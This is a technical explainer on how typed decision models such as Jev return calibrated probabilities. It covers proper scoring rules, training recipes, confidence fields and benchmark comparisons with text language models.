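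Hume calls the reconstruction speculative. The shared state and the direct readout are its better-supported parts, and they fit others' measurements showing that extra questions add little response time. The least certain part is that Jev uses a sparse mixture of experts, a network that activates only some of its weights for each token. Response times are good evidence of which computations Jev shares, but they are weak evidence of how it scores an option and no evidence of what it was rewarded for in training.

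An open model can offer the same interface with different internals. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) notes that Laya's code builds a separate sequence for every question. Its questions can't influence each other either, but the network rereads the ticket for each one.

### Why some scoring rules favour the true probability

Developers who want calibrated probabilities usually train the network to minimise a proper scoring rule. The Brier score and the log score are two common choices, and each has a short proof that it is proper.

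Let q be the true probability of yes and p the probability that the model returns. The Brier penalty is (1 − p)² if the answer is yes and p² if it is no, so its expected value is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The model can't change the last term. The first term is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty.

The log score charges −log of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Suppose the options have true probabilities qⱼ, all above zero, and the model returns pⱼ. The expected penalty for returning the true probabilities, minus the expected penalty for returning pⱼ, is

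Σ qⱼ log(pⱼ/qⱼ) ≤ Σ qⱼ(pⱼ/qⱼ − 1) = Σ pⱼ − Σ qⱼ = 0

The inequality holds because log x is never more than x − 1, and the two are equal only at x = 1. Any set of probabilities other than the true one therefore has a higher expected penalty.

A plain reward for correct answers doesn't have this property. Suppose the correct answer is yes with probability q, and the model picks yes with probability p and earns 1 point if it is right. Its expected reward is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). If q is 0.7, a model with p = 0.7 earns 0.58 on average, while one with p = 1 earns 0.70. When q is above one half, training on this reward pushes p towards 1. *SanSi* (2026) says that such a reward trains the answer and not the probability.

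The two proper rules differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence. When q is 0.7, raising p from 0.7 to 0.99 increases the expected Brier penalty from 0.21 to 0.29 and the expected log penalty from 0.61 to 1.39. The log penalty also has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can make up most of it. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) describes an open model trained on a mixture of the two rules.

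### Why the proofs don't guarantee a calibrated model

The proofs concern one question with a fixed true probability, but training minimises the average penalty over a large set of examples. The ideal model described earlier, which returns the true share of yes answers for every text, has the lowest average penalty. It would be calibrated over the population that the examples came from.

The argument applies only to that population. If the share of yes answers for the same texts is different at another company, as in Molas's spam example, the training penalty does not move the probabilities towards the new share.

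Even on the training population, the model has to be able to represent the right probabilities. Imagine a very simple model that estimates whether a customer is angry by counting exclamation marks, and that can only add a fixed amount of probability for each one. Suppose a third of tickets have none, a third have one and a third have two:

| Exclamation marks | Customers who are angry | Probability with the best Brier score |
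| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 0.0 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.3 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.6 |

These three probabilities are the best that such a model can return, and all of them are wrong. Large networks can represent far more complicated patterns, but they also have limits, and training may stop well short of the best fit.

Too much flexibility causes a different problem, overconfidence on new texts. Most texts appear in the training data only once, with one label, so a large network can memorise those labels and give each a probability close to 1. This brings the penalty on the training examples almost to zero, which means the scoring rule has rewarded the overconfidence. This is why Brom and Weigang describe propriety as a property of the training objective and measure calibration separately.

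### How the open models were trained

Beveridge is a family of open models whose developer has published the training recipe. In *Beveridge*, Jothi (2026) describes two main designs. The smaller has 398 million parameters and, like Laya, is built on a text encoder. Rule-based software extracts amounts and dates from the document and compares them exactly, and the network can combine the results with its own estimate. In Jothi's example, the network alone would give a probability of 0.60 that an invoice total is over a limit. The software finds that it is, and the network puts 80% of its weight on that finding, so the result is 0.85. An exact fact can lead to an uncertain answer because the network has to estimate whether the fact settles the question.

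The larger Beveridge model uses Google's Gemma 4 to score option letters. Jothi trained it on 200,000 questions with a technique called LoRA, leaving Gemma's 26 billion parameters unchanged and training about 11 million additional ones.

Both designs were trained with ordinary cross-entropy, which is equivalent to the log score, a proper scoring rule. Jothi then used held-out examples to choose a separate temperature for each question type. The best temperature for the smaller model's yes-or-no questions was 1.5, which would lower a probability of 0.95 to about 0.88 in a plain two-option softmax. The model was apparently still overconfident after training with a proper scoring rule.

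Nandakishore (2026) reports in *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* that the version of Laya for typed decisions was trained partly by reinforcement learning. In that part of the training, the software adds random noise to the option scores, calculates a reward for each resulting distribution, and shifts the network towards the distributions that earned above-average rewards. The reward combines the log score with 0.75 times the spherical score, another proper scoring rule, which divides the probability of the right option by the length of the probability vector.

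Score questions add a ranked probability score, which accounts for the order of the levels. It compares cumulative probabilities, so it penalizes near misses less. If a customer is Angry on the four-level scale from the payout ticket, putting all the probability on Frustrated gives a penalty of 1/3, while putting it all on Calm gives a penalty of 1. The Brier score would penalize both mistakes equally.

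Even so, the released model is badly calibrated. Its answers matched the reference 76.7% of the time in Nandakishore's test, but the average probability it gave its top answer was 21 percentage points lower. This is partly because the model uses temperatures, inherited from an earlier version, that flatten the probabilities. When Nandakishore retrained the model and left temperatures out, the expected calibration error fell from 0.214 to 0.151, which is still large.

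The way the test is scored may explain some of the remaining underconfidence. Laya also trained on probability distributions from a "teacher", a language model that supplied the labels. If the teacher splits 60 to 40 between two options, a model that learned this split would give the likelier option 0.6. The test always counts that option as correct, so the model looks underconfident.

Some systems skip this training and read option letters from an unchanged language model. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) reports that open language models used this way perform comparably to Jev, and that LoRA training improves them further. The unchanged model's probabilities come from pretraining, which also minimises a log score, but for predicting the next token of ordinary text. Pretraining therefore rewards matching how often "B" follows a passage like the prompt, and only indirectly rewards matching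 how often B is correct.

Language models can also prefer certain letters regardless of the options' content. AnyJev, a tool from Nokia Applied Research, reduces this bias without training. It rotates the options so that each appears under different letters, averages the results, and divides out the remaining preference. Kourtis and Xilouris (2026) tested it on mobile-network decisions in *Type-Safe Decision Frameworks for Agentic 5G Control*. Models such as CLM fall between these systems and fully trained ones. *CogJev* (2026) describes how CLM trains two small scoring networks on top of a language model that stays fixed.

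### What TypeSafe has disclosed about its training method

TypeSafe has disclosed little about its training method, Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions (RLCD). Its documentation presents RLCD as a third way to train an already pretrained language model, alongside reinforcement learning from human feedback and from checkable answers. *JEV versus LLMs* infers from this that Jev started from a pretrained model that TypeSafe has not named. The company says that RLCD optimises probabilities against outcomes, and its chief executive told TechCrunch that the training data are entirely synthetic.

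*Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) lists the format of the training examples, the reward and the loss as undisclosed. Outside readers therefore can't check whether the reward is a proper scoring rule. If the data are synthetic, the word "outcomes" also needs explaining, because the process that generates an invented case also determines its outcome. Even if the method works perfectly, the proofs above would then show only that Jev is calibrated on TypeSafe's invented cases, and nobody outside the company knows how closely those resemble real tickets.

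Reinforcement learning can in principle do the same job as a proper scoring rule. *SanSi* gives a neat example. The model picks an option at random according to its probabilities, and its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability it gave to that option. Let dₖ be 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, and let ∇ stand for the derivative with respect to the network's weights. The average training step then follows

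Σ pₖ(dₖ − pₖ) ∇log pₖ = Σ (dₖ − pₖ) ∇pₖ = −∇ ½ Σ (pₖ − dₖ)²

The right-hand side is the direction that reduces half the Brier score. Subtracting the stated probability from the reward is enough to make it encourage accurate probabilities instead of overconfidence.

If the labels are known, though, a developer can minimise the Brier or log score directly. Antunes and colleagues argue that this reaches the same optimum without the random variation that sampling adds. *SanSi* compared the two approaches in three pairs of training runs. Accuracy was about the same, between 71% and 73%, but calibration error was lower with reinforcement learning in every pair, averaging 0.076 against 0.093 with direct minimisation. The advantage is modest and comes from only three pairs, and TypeSafe's reward may be quite unlike *SanSi*'s.

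### Larger models as the reference

TypeSafe has not published results on public benchmarks. According to Tang and Zheng, its launch post instead evaluates Jev on sample workflows, using the average answer of two frontier models as the reference.

This evaluation measures agreement with the reference models. Suppose they give an average probability of 0.9 to each of 100 statements, of which 70 are true. A model that also returns 0.9 for each statement matches the reference perfectly but is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A model that returns 0.7 is calibrated on these statements but has an error of 0.2 on each one under this evaluation. Averaging two models' probabilities reduces the effect of mistakes that only one of them makes, but not of mistakes they share, and models trained on similar text probably share many.

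The benchmark that Nandakishore used for Laya takes its labels from three samples of a fairly small language model, the teacher. When the benchmark's makers compared a fresh sample from the teacher with labels based on the others, the two agreed only 73.5% of the time, which is lower than Laya's score of 76.7%. The makers warn that a score much above 75% means a model has learned the teacher's quirks instead of the task. They also mention a duplicate invoice that the teacher missed, so a model that caught it would have lost marks.

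TypeSafe's choice has some merit, because many of the questions people put to Jev have no recorded answer. For "does this customer need a reply today?", the average of two strong models may be the best reference a company can afford at scale. A result like this can support a claim that Jev reaches similar judgments at a much lower price, but not that its probabilities are calibrated, because showing that requires knowing how often the answers were right. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026) notes that TypeSafe has published no calibration metrics.

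### The confidence field

For a Choice, Jev's confidence field is the rescaled top probability given earlier, so anyone who knows the number of options can convert it back. The same confidence threshold requires a higher top probability when there are fewer options. A confidence of 0.8 corresponds to a top probability of 0.90 with two options, 0.85 with four and 0.80 with 255.

For a Score, the field also depends on how far the probability is spread along the scale. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, give TypeSafe's formula for n levels numbered from 0, where m is the most likely level:

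D = Σ pᵢ |i − m|

D₀ = (1/n) Σ |i − (n − 1)/2|

confidence = max(0, 1 − D/D₀)

D is the average distance from the most likely level, and D₀ is the average distance from the middle of the scale when every level is equally likely.

Suppose Jev rates a customer on the scale calm (0), frustrated but polite (1) and furious (2), and returns probabilities of 0.40, 0.00 and 0.60. The most likely level is furious. D is 0.40 × 2 = 0.80 and D₀ is 2/3, so 1 − D/D₀ is −0.2 and the confidence field shows 0. If the 0.40 moves from calm to frustrated but polite, the confidence rises to 0.40 and the top probability stays at 0.60.

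Only the top probability can be calibrated in the sense of the last section, because only it is an estimate of how often the answer is right. If Jev is calibrated on such tickets, "furious" is right for 60% of them, whether the confidence field shows 0 or 0.40. A developer could use labelled examples to measure how often answers with a given confidence are right, but the result would be a new set of probabilities. The field itself measures how concentrated the distribution is, which may be useful for flagging tickets where Jev splits the probability between opposite ends of a scale.

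Products also define "confidence" differently. Brom and Weigang point out that Laya calculates "confidence" from entropy, a different measure of spread, and reports the top probability as "answer_confidence". These two values can rank answers in opposite orders. For example, the distribution (0.65, 0.175, 0.175) has a higher top probability than (0.60, 0.40, 0.00) but a lower entropy-based confidence, 0.19 compared with 0.39.

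### Two decimals and exact zeros

The 0.01 steps in Jev's probabilities matter most for rare events. Rafe and Das used Jev to extract facts from police reports of road crashes, and none of its 2.4 million answers was below 0.01. Several of the events they looked for occur in fewer than 1% of crashes. Suppose an event occurs in one report in a thousand. Even if Jev returns its minimum of 0.01 for all 200,000 reports, adding up the probabilities gives an estimate of 2,000 events, when the actual number is 200. Even a better model would need smaller steps or a correction afterwards to fix this.

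Choice answers can contain exact zeros. Brom and Weigang gave Jev short requests with five possible intents each, and about three quarters of the answers put exactly 1.00 on one option and 0.00 on the other four. The crash study's results differed, possibly because many of its questions asked only whether something was present.

Softmax can't produce a true zero, because exp(z) is always positive. If Jev uses softmax, a returned 0 has been rounded from some positive value below about 0.005. If 255 options were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 0.0039, and plain rounding would turn them all into zeros.

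Options that receive a probability of zero are sometimes correct. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, had Jev choose among 77 customer intents and found that answers with a probability of 1.0 were correct 97.5% of the time. In the other 2.5%, the correct intent was one that Jev had given a probability at or near 0.

A probability of 0 causes particular problems when software calculates with it. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0, its log score for that case is infinite, and so is its average. Testers avoid this by replacing zeros with a small number, but the result then depends on the number they choose. Each such mistake scores 27.6 if zeros are replaced with 10⁻¹² and 5.3 if they are replaced with 0.005. The Brier score doesn't have this problem because, summed over the options, it is at most 2 for any answer.

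Corrections also fail once Jev has rounded a probability to 0.00. Adjusting for a different base rate means multiplying the odds, and zero odds stay at zero. Changing the temperature doesn't help either, because the original scores are gone. If a developer multiplies probabilities from several documents to find the most likely culprit, a single 0.00 rules out an option that all the other documents support. Replacing zeros with a small positive number before combining them prevents this, but the developer has to choose that number without knowing the value Jev rounded away.

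## How these numbers differ from a text model's estimates

Developers can also get a probability for the payout ticket from an ordinary text model in four main ways. The resulting numbers look alike but are probabilities of different events.

### What each number is a probability of

A text model computes a probability for every possible next token before it writes one. Software can use these to calculate the probability of an answer, which is the chance that the model writes exactly those words after that prompt. Suppose a model is asked to name the largest city in the United States, and gives "New York City" 0.50, "New York" 0.45 and "Los Angeles" 0.05. The model is 95% likely to answer correctly, but neither correct wording has a probability above 0.50.

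Longer answers also get lower probabilities, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Researchers often adjust for length by taking the geometric mean instead, so an answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 scores 0.65 rather than 0.27. This replaces the probability of writing that answer with a score that isn't the probability of any event.

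Both problems disappear when the prompt labels each option with a letter and the software compares only the probabilities of those letters. Several of the open typed decision models work this way.

In another method, P(True), a developer shows the model a question and the model's own answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probability that the model writes "True". This resembles a Noul for the statement "this answer is right". The answer's exact wording should matter less here, because the model doesn't have to produce it. But P(True) covers one answer at a time, so if a developer runs it for all four support teams, the numbers can add up to more or less than 1, whereas the probabilities in a Choice add up to 1.

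A developer can also run the same prompt several times with some randomness and count how often the answers agree. If eight of ten runs pick billing, the agreement is 0.8, which estimates the chance that another run would pick billing. For a model that answers immediately with a letter, this is only a noisy estimate of the letter's token probability at that level of randomness. Repeated runs are more informative when the model reasons first, because different runs can reach different answers. But a model that makes the same mistake in every run will still have an agreement of 1.0.

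The simplest way to get a probability from a text model is to ask for one. The model writes "Billing, 90%", and researchers call the 90% verbalized confidence. Taken literally, it is the probability that the ticket belongs to billing, which is what the developer wants to know. This method needs only the model's text, so it also works with the commercial services that don't return token probabilities.

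A typed decision model's distribution is meant to describe the same event, assuming exactly one of the listed options is right. Only tests can show whether its probabilities have that meaning, and the same is true of any number from a text model.

### Why a written "90%" is generated text

When a text model writes "90%", it generates the number the same way it generates any other text. The stated probability of 0.90 is separate from the model's probability of writing "90" instead of "80" or "95". Nothing in this process makes the written number match how often such answers are right. People's writing habits probably influence the number too, since people write "95%" far more often than "83%".

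In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to classify text and state its confidence. On SST-2, a dataset of positive and negative film reviews, the model gave only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. Across four datasets, the five most common values made up 92% of all stated confidences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern, and letting the models reason first didn't remove it.

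A text model's confidence values cluster, so a developer has few places to set a threshold. On SST-2, when the least confident 23.6% of answers were rejected, the rest were 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, the developer had to reject 39.7%, because the model produced no confidence values between those two cutoffs.

The token probabilities behind the digits can fill these gaps. Suppose the model writes "95", but gave the first digit a probability of 0.7 of being 9 and 0.3 of being 8, and the second digit 0.8 of being 5 and 0.2 of being 0. The expected value is

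10 × (9 × 0.7 + 8 × 0.3) + (5 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2) = 91

This method treats the two digits as independent, which is an approximation. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that the method produced at least 630 distinct values on every dataset, and that on SST-2 a developer could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of answers. The finer values made thresholds easier to set, but calibration barely improved, with ECE falling from 0.235 to 0.234.

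Typed models' estimates can also cluster. Jev, for example, gave many answers of exactly 1.00, so reading a distribution directly doesn't guarantee a useful spread of values.

### Stated confidence against token probability

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, compared models' token probabilities with their stated confidence on 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They read the token probability of the option that each model chose. In a separate pass, they showed the model the question with its answer and asked it to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0).

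They report an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for token probability. This looks like a clear win for token probability, but the comparison gave only one side a correction. The researchers had adjusted the token probabilities with a temperature fitted on 1,000 other questions, and had left stated confidence as it was. Their supplementary figures include the missing versions:

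| | Token ECE, uncorrected | Token ECE, corrected | Stated ECE, uncorrected | Stated ECE, corrected | Token AUROC | Stated AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.388 | 0.033 | 0.241 | 0.018 | 0.631 | 0.533 |
| GPT-4o | 0.257 | 0.037 | 0.266 | 0.001 | 0.746 | 0.546 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.242 | 0.107 | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.681 | 0.559 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.290 | 0.079 | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.703 | 0.604 |

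Without corrections, token probability was the worse calibrated of the two for three of the four models. The correction for stated confidence was isotonic regression, which replaces each stated value with the observed share of right answers while never letting a higher value map to a lower share. It brought the error below that of the corrected token probabilities for every model. (The paper's text gives the corrected range as 0.005 to 0.032, although its own table has 0.001 for GPT-4o.)

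The difference that remains after correction is in AUROC, which here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Neither correction can improve it. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.533, barely better than guessing, so its corrected values probably all lie near the model's overall accuracy of 55%. Like the constant forecaster's probabilities, they are nearly calibrated but give little help in deciding which answers to check.

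The advantage in AUROC also depends on how testers read the token probability. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested 20 combinations of five open models and four question sets. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and changed only the text placed before the answer when they read its token probability. The answer followed either a bare question or the prompt that had originally produced it, which asked for a best guess and a probability.

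| Average over 20 combinations | Token probability after a bare question | Token probability after the original prompt | Stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.568 | 0.757 | 0.702 |
| ECE | 0.309 | 0.308 | 0.433 |

Stated confidence ranks the same answers better than the first reading of the token scores does, but worse than the second. Switching from the first reading to the second changed which method had the better AUROC in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only changes that the statistical intervals supported. It also changed which method had the better ECE in 8 combinations, although the average ECEs were nearly equal. The average token score rose from 0.149 to 0.732, so the first reading was mostly underconfident and the second was overconfident in every combination.

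Most of the change in AUROC came from the instruction. Asking for a short guess, with no mention of confidence, removed the advantage of stated confidence. A chat model may answer a question without that instruction by starting a full sentence, which would make a one-word answer improbable however well the model's training covers the fact. A typed decision model allows less variation in the prompt because its software fixes the text around the options. But the developer still writes the question and the option descriptions, and changing their wording can change the probabilities.

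Results vary between tasks too. On Merdjanovska and colleagues' four classification datasets, stated confidence beat token probability on both AUROC (0.661 against 0.623) and ECE (0.235 against 0.283). Agreement among four samples did worse than either (AUROC 0.573, ECE 0.296) and required four answers instead of one. Random numbers had an ECE of 0.223, better than all but one of the real methods, which is another reason not to rank methods by ECE alone.

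Agreement among four samples nonetheless initially ranked first of five methods on a different measure, which tracks accuracy as a developer rejects more low-confidence answers. Four samples can produce only a few levels of agreement, so many answers tie, and the developer has to keep or reject each tied group whole. The researchers had drawn straight lines between the resulting points, which credited the method with thresholds that don't exist. When they drew steps instead, its score fell from 0.808 to 0.683 and it ranked last.

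### When the questions are in another language

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compares stated confidence with token probability in English and 16 African languages. On translated exam questions in the African languages, the average expected calibration error (ECE) across seven models was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability. In English the two were about equal. The prompts for the two methods sometimes led to different answers, but stated confidence still had the higher error in the African languages on questions where the answers matched.

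Both numbers also separated right from wrong answers less well in the African languages. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.60 there and 0.82 in English, and stated confidence had 0.54 and 0.71. Accuracy in the African languages was half as high as in English. Grimbly tried to adjust for difficulty but could not determine how much of the AUROC gap comes from weaker confidence estimates and how much from questions that are harder for the models.

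Grimbly then measured what share of African-language questions a model could answer, taking its most confident answers first, without exceeding its error rate in English. Ranking answers by token probability allowed an average of 7.6%, while a perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 50.8%. Platt scaling, the correction that Molas recommends for spam filters, lowered the ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05 but left the share of answerable questions unchanged, because it doesn't reorder the answers. Ranking by agreement among samples did even worse. For the three models tested with both 10 and 40 samples, no threshold met the English error rate.

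### Training a model to state its confidence

Stated confidence has one clear advantage over a distribution on declared options, which is that nobody has to list the answers first. A text model can write a proof or a diagnosis and attach a number to it. Developers can also train the number. One reward for reinforcement learning is

R = z − (c − z)²

where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier penalty, so the reward favours stating the true chance that the answer is right.

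A text model gets feedback only on the numbers it writes. Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for each value is proportional to how often the model writes it. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right, and the model states either 0.95 or 0.70. If it writes 0.70 half the time, the average training signal towards 0.70 is about 25 times as strong as when it writes 0.70 once in a hundred runs. A model that starts out writing 0.95 almost every time therefore learns the better value very slowly.

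Training Qwen3-8B with this reward reduced its calibration error but didn't improve its AUROC. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the model first on examples whose confidence values cover the whole scale. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own result. If 60% of the answers are right, for example, right answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, and the average is still 0.6:

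0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6

The model learns confidence targets from all answers but learns reasoning only from correct ones, so that it doesn't learn to imitate its mistakes. Across 16 benchmarks, this first stage lowered calibration error and improved discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods tested, while accuracy stayed about the same.

A typed model trained directly on the log score doesn't have this problem of rarely tried values, because every labelled example adjusts the probability itself. But this method needs options and labels, while a text model can learn from any answer a program can check.

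### What a single pass misses

Text models can also work through a problem before they answer. A neural network has a fixed number of layers, so one pass allows only a fixed number of sequential steps. When a model writes, each token becomes input to the next pass, so a long calculation can spread over as many passes as it needs. Typed decision models answer faster because they skip this process, but they lose the extra steps of calculation.

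Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Can't Jev Decide?*, measured this drawback with computer-generated logs in which many users join and leave projects. Some questions were about what happened on one day, and others were about which projects a user belonged to at the end, which requires combining all of that user's changes. In another test, the models judged whether summaries of the log were correct, and some summaries left out the latest change. For comparison, the researchers ran Qwen3.8-27B in a single pass and again with written reasoning.

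| Correct answers, logs of up to 8,000 tokens | Jev | Qwen, single pass | Qwen, reasoning first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What happened on one day | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Final projects after 2 to 16 changes | 84% | 77% | 96% |
| Final projects after 16 changes | 64% | 77% | 100% |
| Rejecting an out-of-date summary | 70% | 74% | 95% |

The two Qwen columns are the best evidence that reasoning causes the difference, since they come from the same network. Asking Jev to think step by step changed almost nothing, because it can't write out the steps.

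Yang and colleagues conclude that Jev can't make a decision that a text model makes only by writing out intermediate steps. Their own experiments suggest a narrower limit, at least for the logs. When they removed the other users' entries, Jev made no errors combining all 16 changes. When they moved the user's entries to the end and replaced everyone else's with essay text, it was right 99% of the time. Similar records were interfering with the relevant ones. A developer whose records carry user IDs could filter them with ordinary code before sending the request.

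Outdated summaries are more dangerous because Jev's probabilities give little warning of the errors they cause. When the researchers added an outdated summary to the log, Jev chose the outdated answer in 61% to 100% of the cases where it was an option, depending on the log's length and the number of changes. Jev's top probability separated right from wrong answers fairly well when Jev had to work out the state itself (AUROC 0.83), but hardly at all when the error came from an outdated summary (0.53).

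The study also covers 738 existing benchmark questions about medical abstracts, banking messages and written rules. Jev correctly answered 97.5% of the questions that Qwen got right in a single pass without reasoning, but only 74% of the 92 that Qwen got wrong. Its accuracy fell from 99% on questions that took Qwen fewer than 250 tokens of reasoning to 50% on those that took more than 4,000. The researchers had excluded questions that Qwen usually got wrong even with reasoning, so these figures show where Jev fails but are not a fair comparison of the two.

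Most of Jev's errors came from a hard set of questions about policies, dates and rules with several steps, where it scored 73% and the reasoning model scored 99%. The controlled tests did not measure counting or arithmetic separately, but one published example from the real tasks needs a short calculation, and Jev got it wrong.

The researchers also gave Jev the option to hand a question to a stronger model. Jev chose it for 1.6% of the questions, including only 3 of the 40 it otherwise answered wrongly. When the same number of questions were handed off because their top probability was low, the remaining answers were more accurate than when Jev chose.

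Reasoning improves answers more reliably than it improves probabilities. Chen and colleagues let Qwen3.8-27B write up to 2,048 tokens before they read its answer probabilities. Accuracy rose from 70.2% to 75.6%, but average confidence rose from 81.4% to 97.4%, and the Brier score worsened from 0.391 to 0.430. Confidence probably rose because the answer token follows reasoning that already supports one option, so the probability of that option is close to 1 even if the reasoning contains a mistake. Very short reasoning could also hurt accuracy, which fell from 69.7% to 56.3% for one model with a 128-token limit.

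### The same questions put to both kinds of model

The largest direct comparison is Chen and colleagues' System1-Arena, whose main part gives 29 models the same 78,362 questions from 87 tasks. Typed models return their own distributions, and open text models supply token probabilities for the option labels. Closed text models write a number for each option, and the software rescales these numbers to sum to 1. System1-Arena sums the Brier score over all options, so a yes-or-no question scores twice what the earlier formula would give.

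| | Source of the probabilities | Accuracy | Brier score | Cost per 1,000 requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Written after reasoning | 81.1% | 0.232 | $10.38 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Written | 77.4% | 0.340 | $2.83 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Answer tokens | 73.9% | 0.474 | Run locally |
| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B | Typed model | 73.0% | 0.343 | Run locally |
| Jev | Typed model | 72.6% | 0.349 | $0.052 |
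| GPT-6 Luna | Written | 71.2% | 0.461 | $0.143 |
| OpenAI Decisions API | Typed model | 68.6% | 0.424 | $0.111 |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the most accurate answers and the best probabilities, at about 200 times Jev's price. Among the cheaper models, Jev and the largest Decision 2.0 model did much better on the Brier score than text models of similar accuracy. Gemma-4-31B was slightly more accurate than either, but it gave its chosen option a probability of at least 0.999 on 87% of questions while being right on only 74%.

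These scores are for the probabilities as the models supplied them. The results from Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a fitted correction could remove much of Gemma's disadvantage, so the ranking matters most to a developer who has no labelled examples to fit one.

The comparison between GPT-6 Luna and the Decisions API is the closest to a controlled one, because both use the same language model. The Decisions API, which is the typed interface, had the better Brier score but was 2.6 points less accurate. Its accuracy fell most on subjective judgments, from 69.0% to 38.3%. Extra training for decisions seems to help more than the interface alone. Decision-2.0-Vega-27B was 2.9 points more accurate than Qwen3.8-27B, the model it started from, and its Brier score was 0.048 lower.

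Text models did better than Jev when each decision affected what happened next. In live environments, from web shopping to driving, Jev succeeded in 17.4% of attempts, GPT-6 Luna in 22.9%, and Gemma-4-31B in 32.9%, the highest success rate. Jev and Luna were closer on single steps from recorded agent tasks, where Jev was right 67.8% of the time and Luna 69.1%.

Text annotation in the social sciences is closer to what Jev's makers recommend it for. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compares Jev with 19 language models on 7,977 items from 18 tasks, including identifying a dialect and identifying a book's ideology. Jev's accuracy was statistically level with the best language model's under both of the study's comparisons only on those two tasks. Labelling all the items cost $0.21 with Jev and $0.34 to $62.99 with the language models. On the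 median task, the best language model cost 44 times as much as Jev.

The study also combined the two approaches, keeping Jev's label when the confidence was above a threshold and sending the remaining items to a language model. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the language model, the combination scored 0.639, against 0.622 for Haiku alone, at 27% of Haiku's cost.

How much a typed answer saves depends on how much the text model would otherwise write. In the political science replications in *JEV versus LLMs*, GPT-6 Luna used only about four output tokens per answer, while Jev billed 1.2 to 3.3 times as many input tokens per decision because it counts the question and every option as input. A typed answer saves little output when the text model would write only a label, although that label comes without a probability.

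## Whether the answers to related questions fit together

Probabilities for related statements constrain each other, and they are coherent when they satisfy those constraints. If a ticket has a 0.89 chance of needing a reply today, it has a 0.11 chance of not needing one. The chance that it is both urgent and about billing can't be higher than the chance that it is urgent. And if a developer splits the technical team into web and mobile, the probabilities for the two new teams should add up to the probability for the old one.

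The probabilities within one Choice always sum to 1, but nothing keeps the probabilities for related questions consistent, because the model answers each question separately. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to "this customer needs a reply today" and 0.6 to "this customer does not need a reply today". Someone who treated these as fair prices for two $1 bets would pay $1.30 and always get back $1. A program with a threshold of 0.5 would accept both statements, so its action would depend on how the developer phrased the question.

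### Negations and groups of labels

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev on 160 items, each with three labels of which exactly one applies. For 100 items the question was whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For the other 60 it was whether passages from a medical paper support a yes, a no or neither. They asked Jev ten questions about each item: three about each label (whether it applies, whether it doesn't, and whether one of the other two does) and a Choice among all three labels. They put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B and read the probability of its first token.

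| Rule | Average violation, Jev | Average violation, Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "It is X" and "it is not X" sum to 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| "It is X" and "it is Y or Z" sum to 1 | 0.054 | 0.343 |
| "It is X", "it is Y" and "it is Z" sum to 1 | 0.141 | 0.319 |
| A label has the same probability as a Noul and in the Choice | 0.091 | 0.131 |

Jev came closer to satisfying every rule, but its violations on negations were still about five times what random variation between identical requests would produce. In 31 of the 480 pairs, it answered yes to both a statement and its negation. Qwen usually erred the other way, answering no to both in 196 pairs. When Qwen wrote out its probabilities, its average violation fell to 0.122, so much of its incoherence came from how the researchers read the probability.

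Jev's three single-label probabilities summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, so the probabilities should average 1/3 whichever labels are right. Jev's averaged 0.380, so Li and colleagues could show without any labelled answers that it overestimates such statements. Every question here stated how many labels applied, unlike in the test with 28 emotions.

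The violations were largest when Jev's probability for a label was near one half. They averaged 0.142 when the probability was within 0.2 of one half, and 0.018 when it was at least 0.4 away. A developer who acts only on answers near 0 or 1 will therefore seldom encounter them. Some of the effect may come from wording rather than logic, because "it is not X" and "it is Y or Z" describe the same event, yet Jev's probabilities for them differed by 0.060 on average.

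Coherence alone is a weak requirement. A model that gave every label a probability of 1/3 and every negation 2/3 would satisfy all the rules in the table, but its answers would be useless because they would be the same for every input, like a forecast of a 30% chance of rain every morning.

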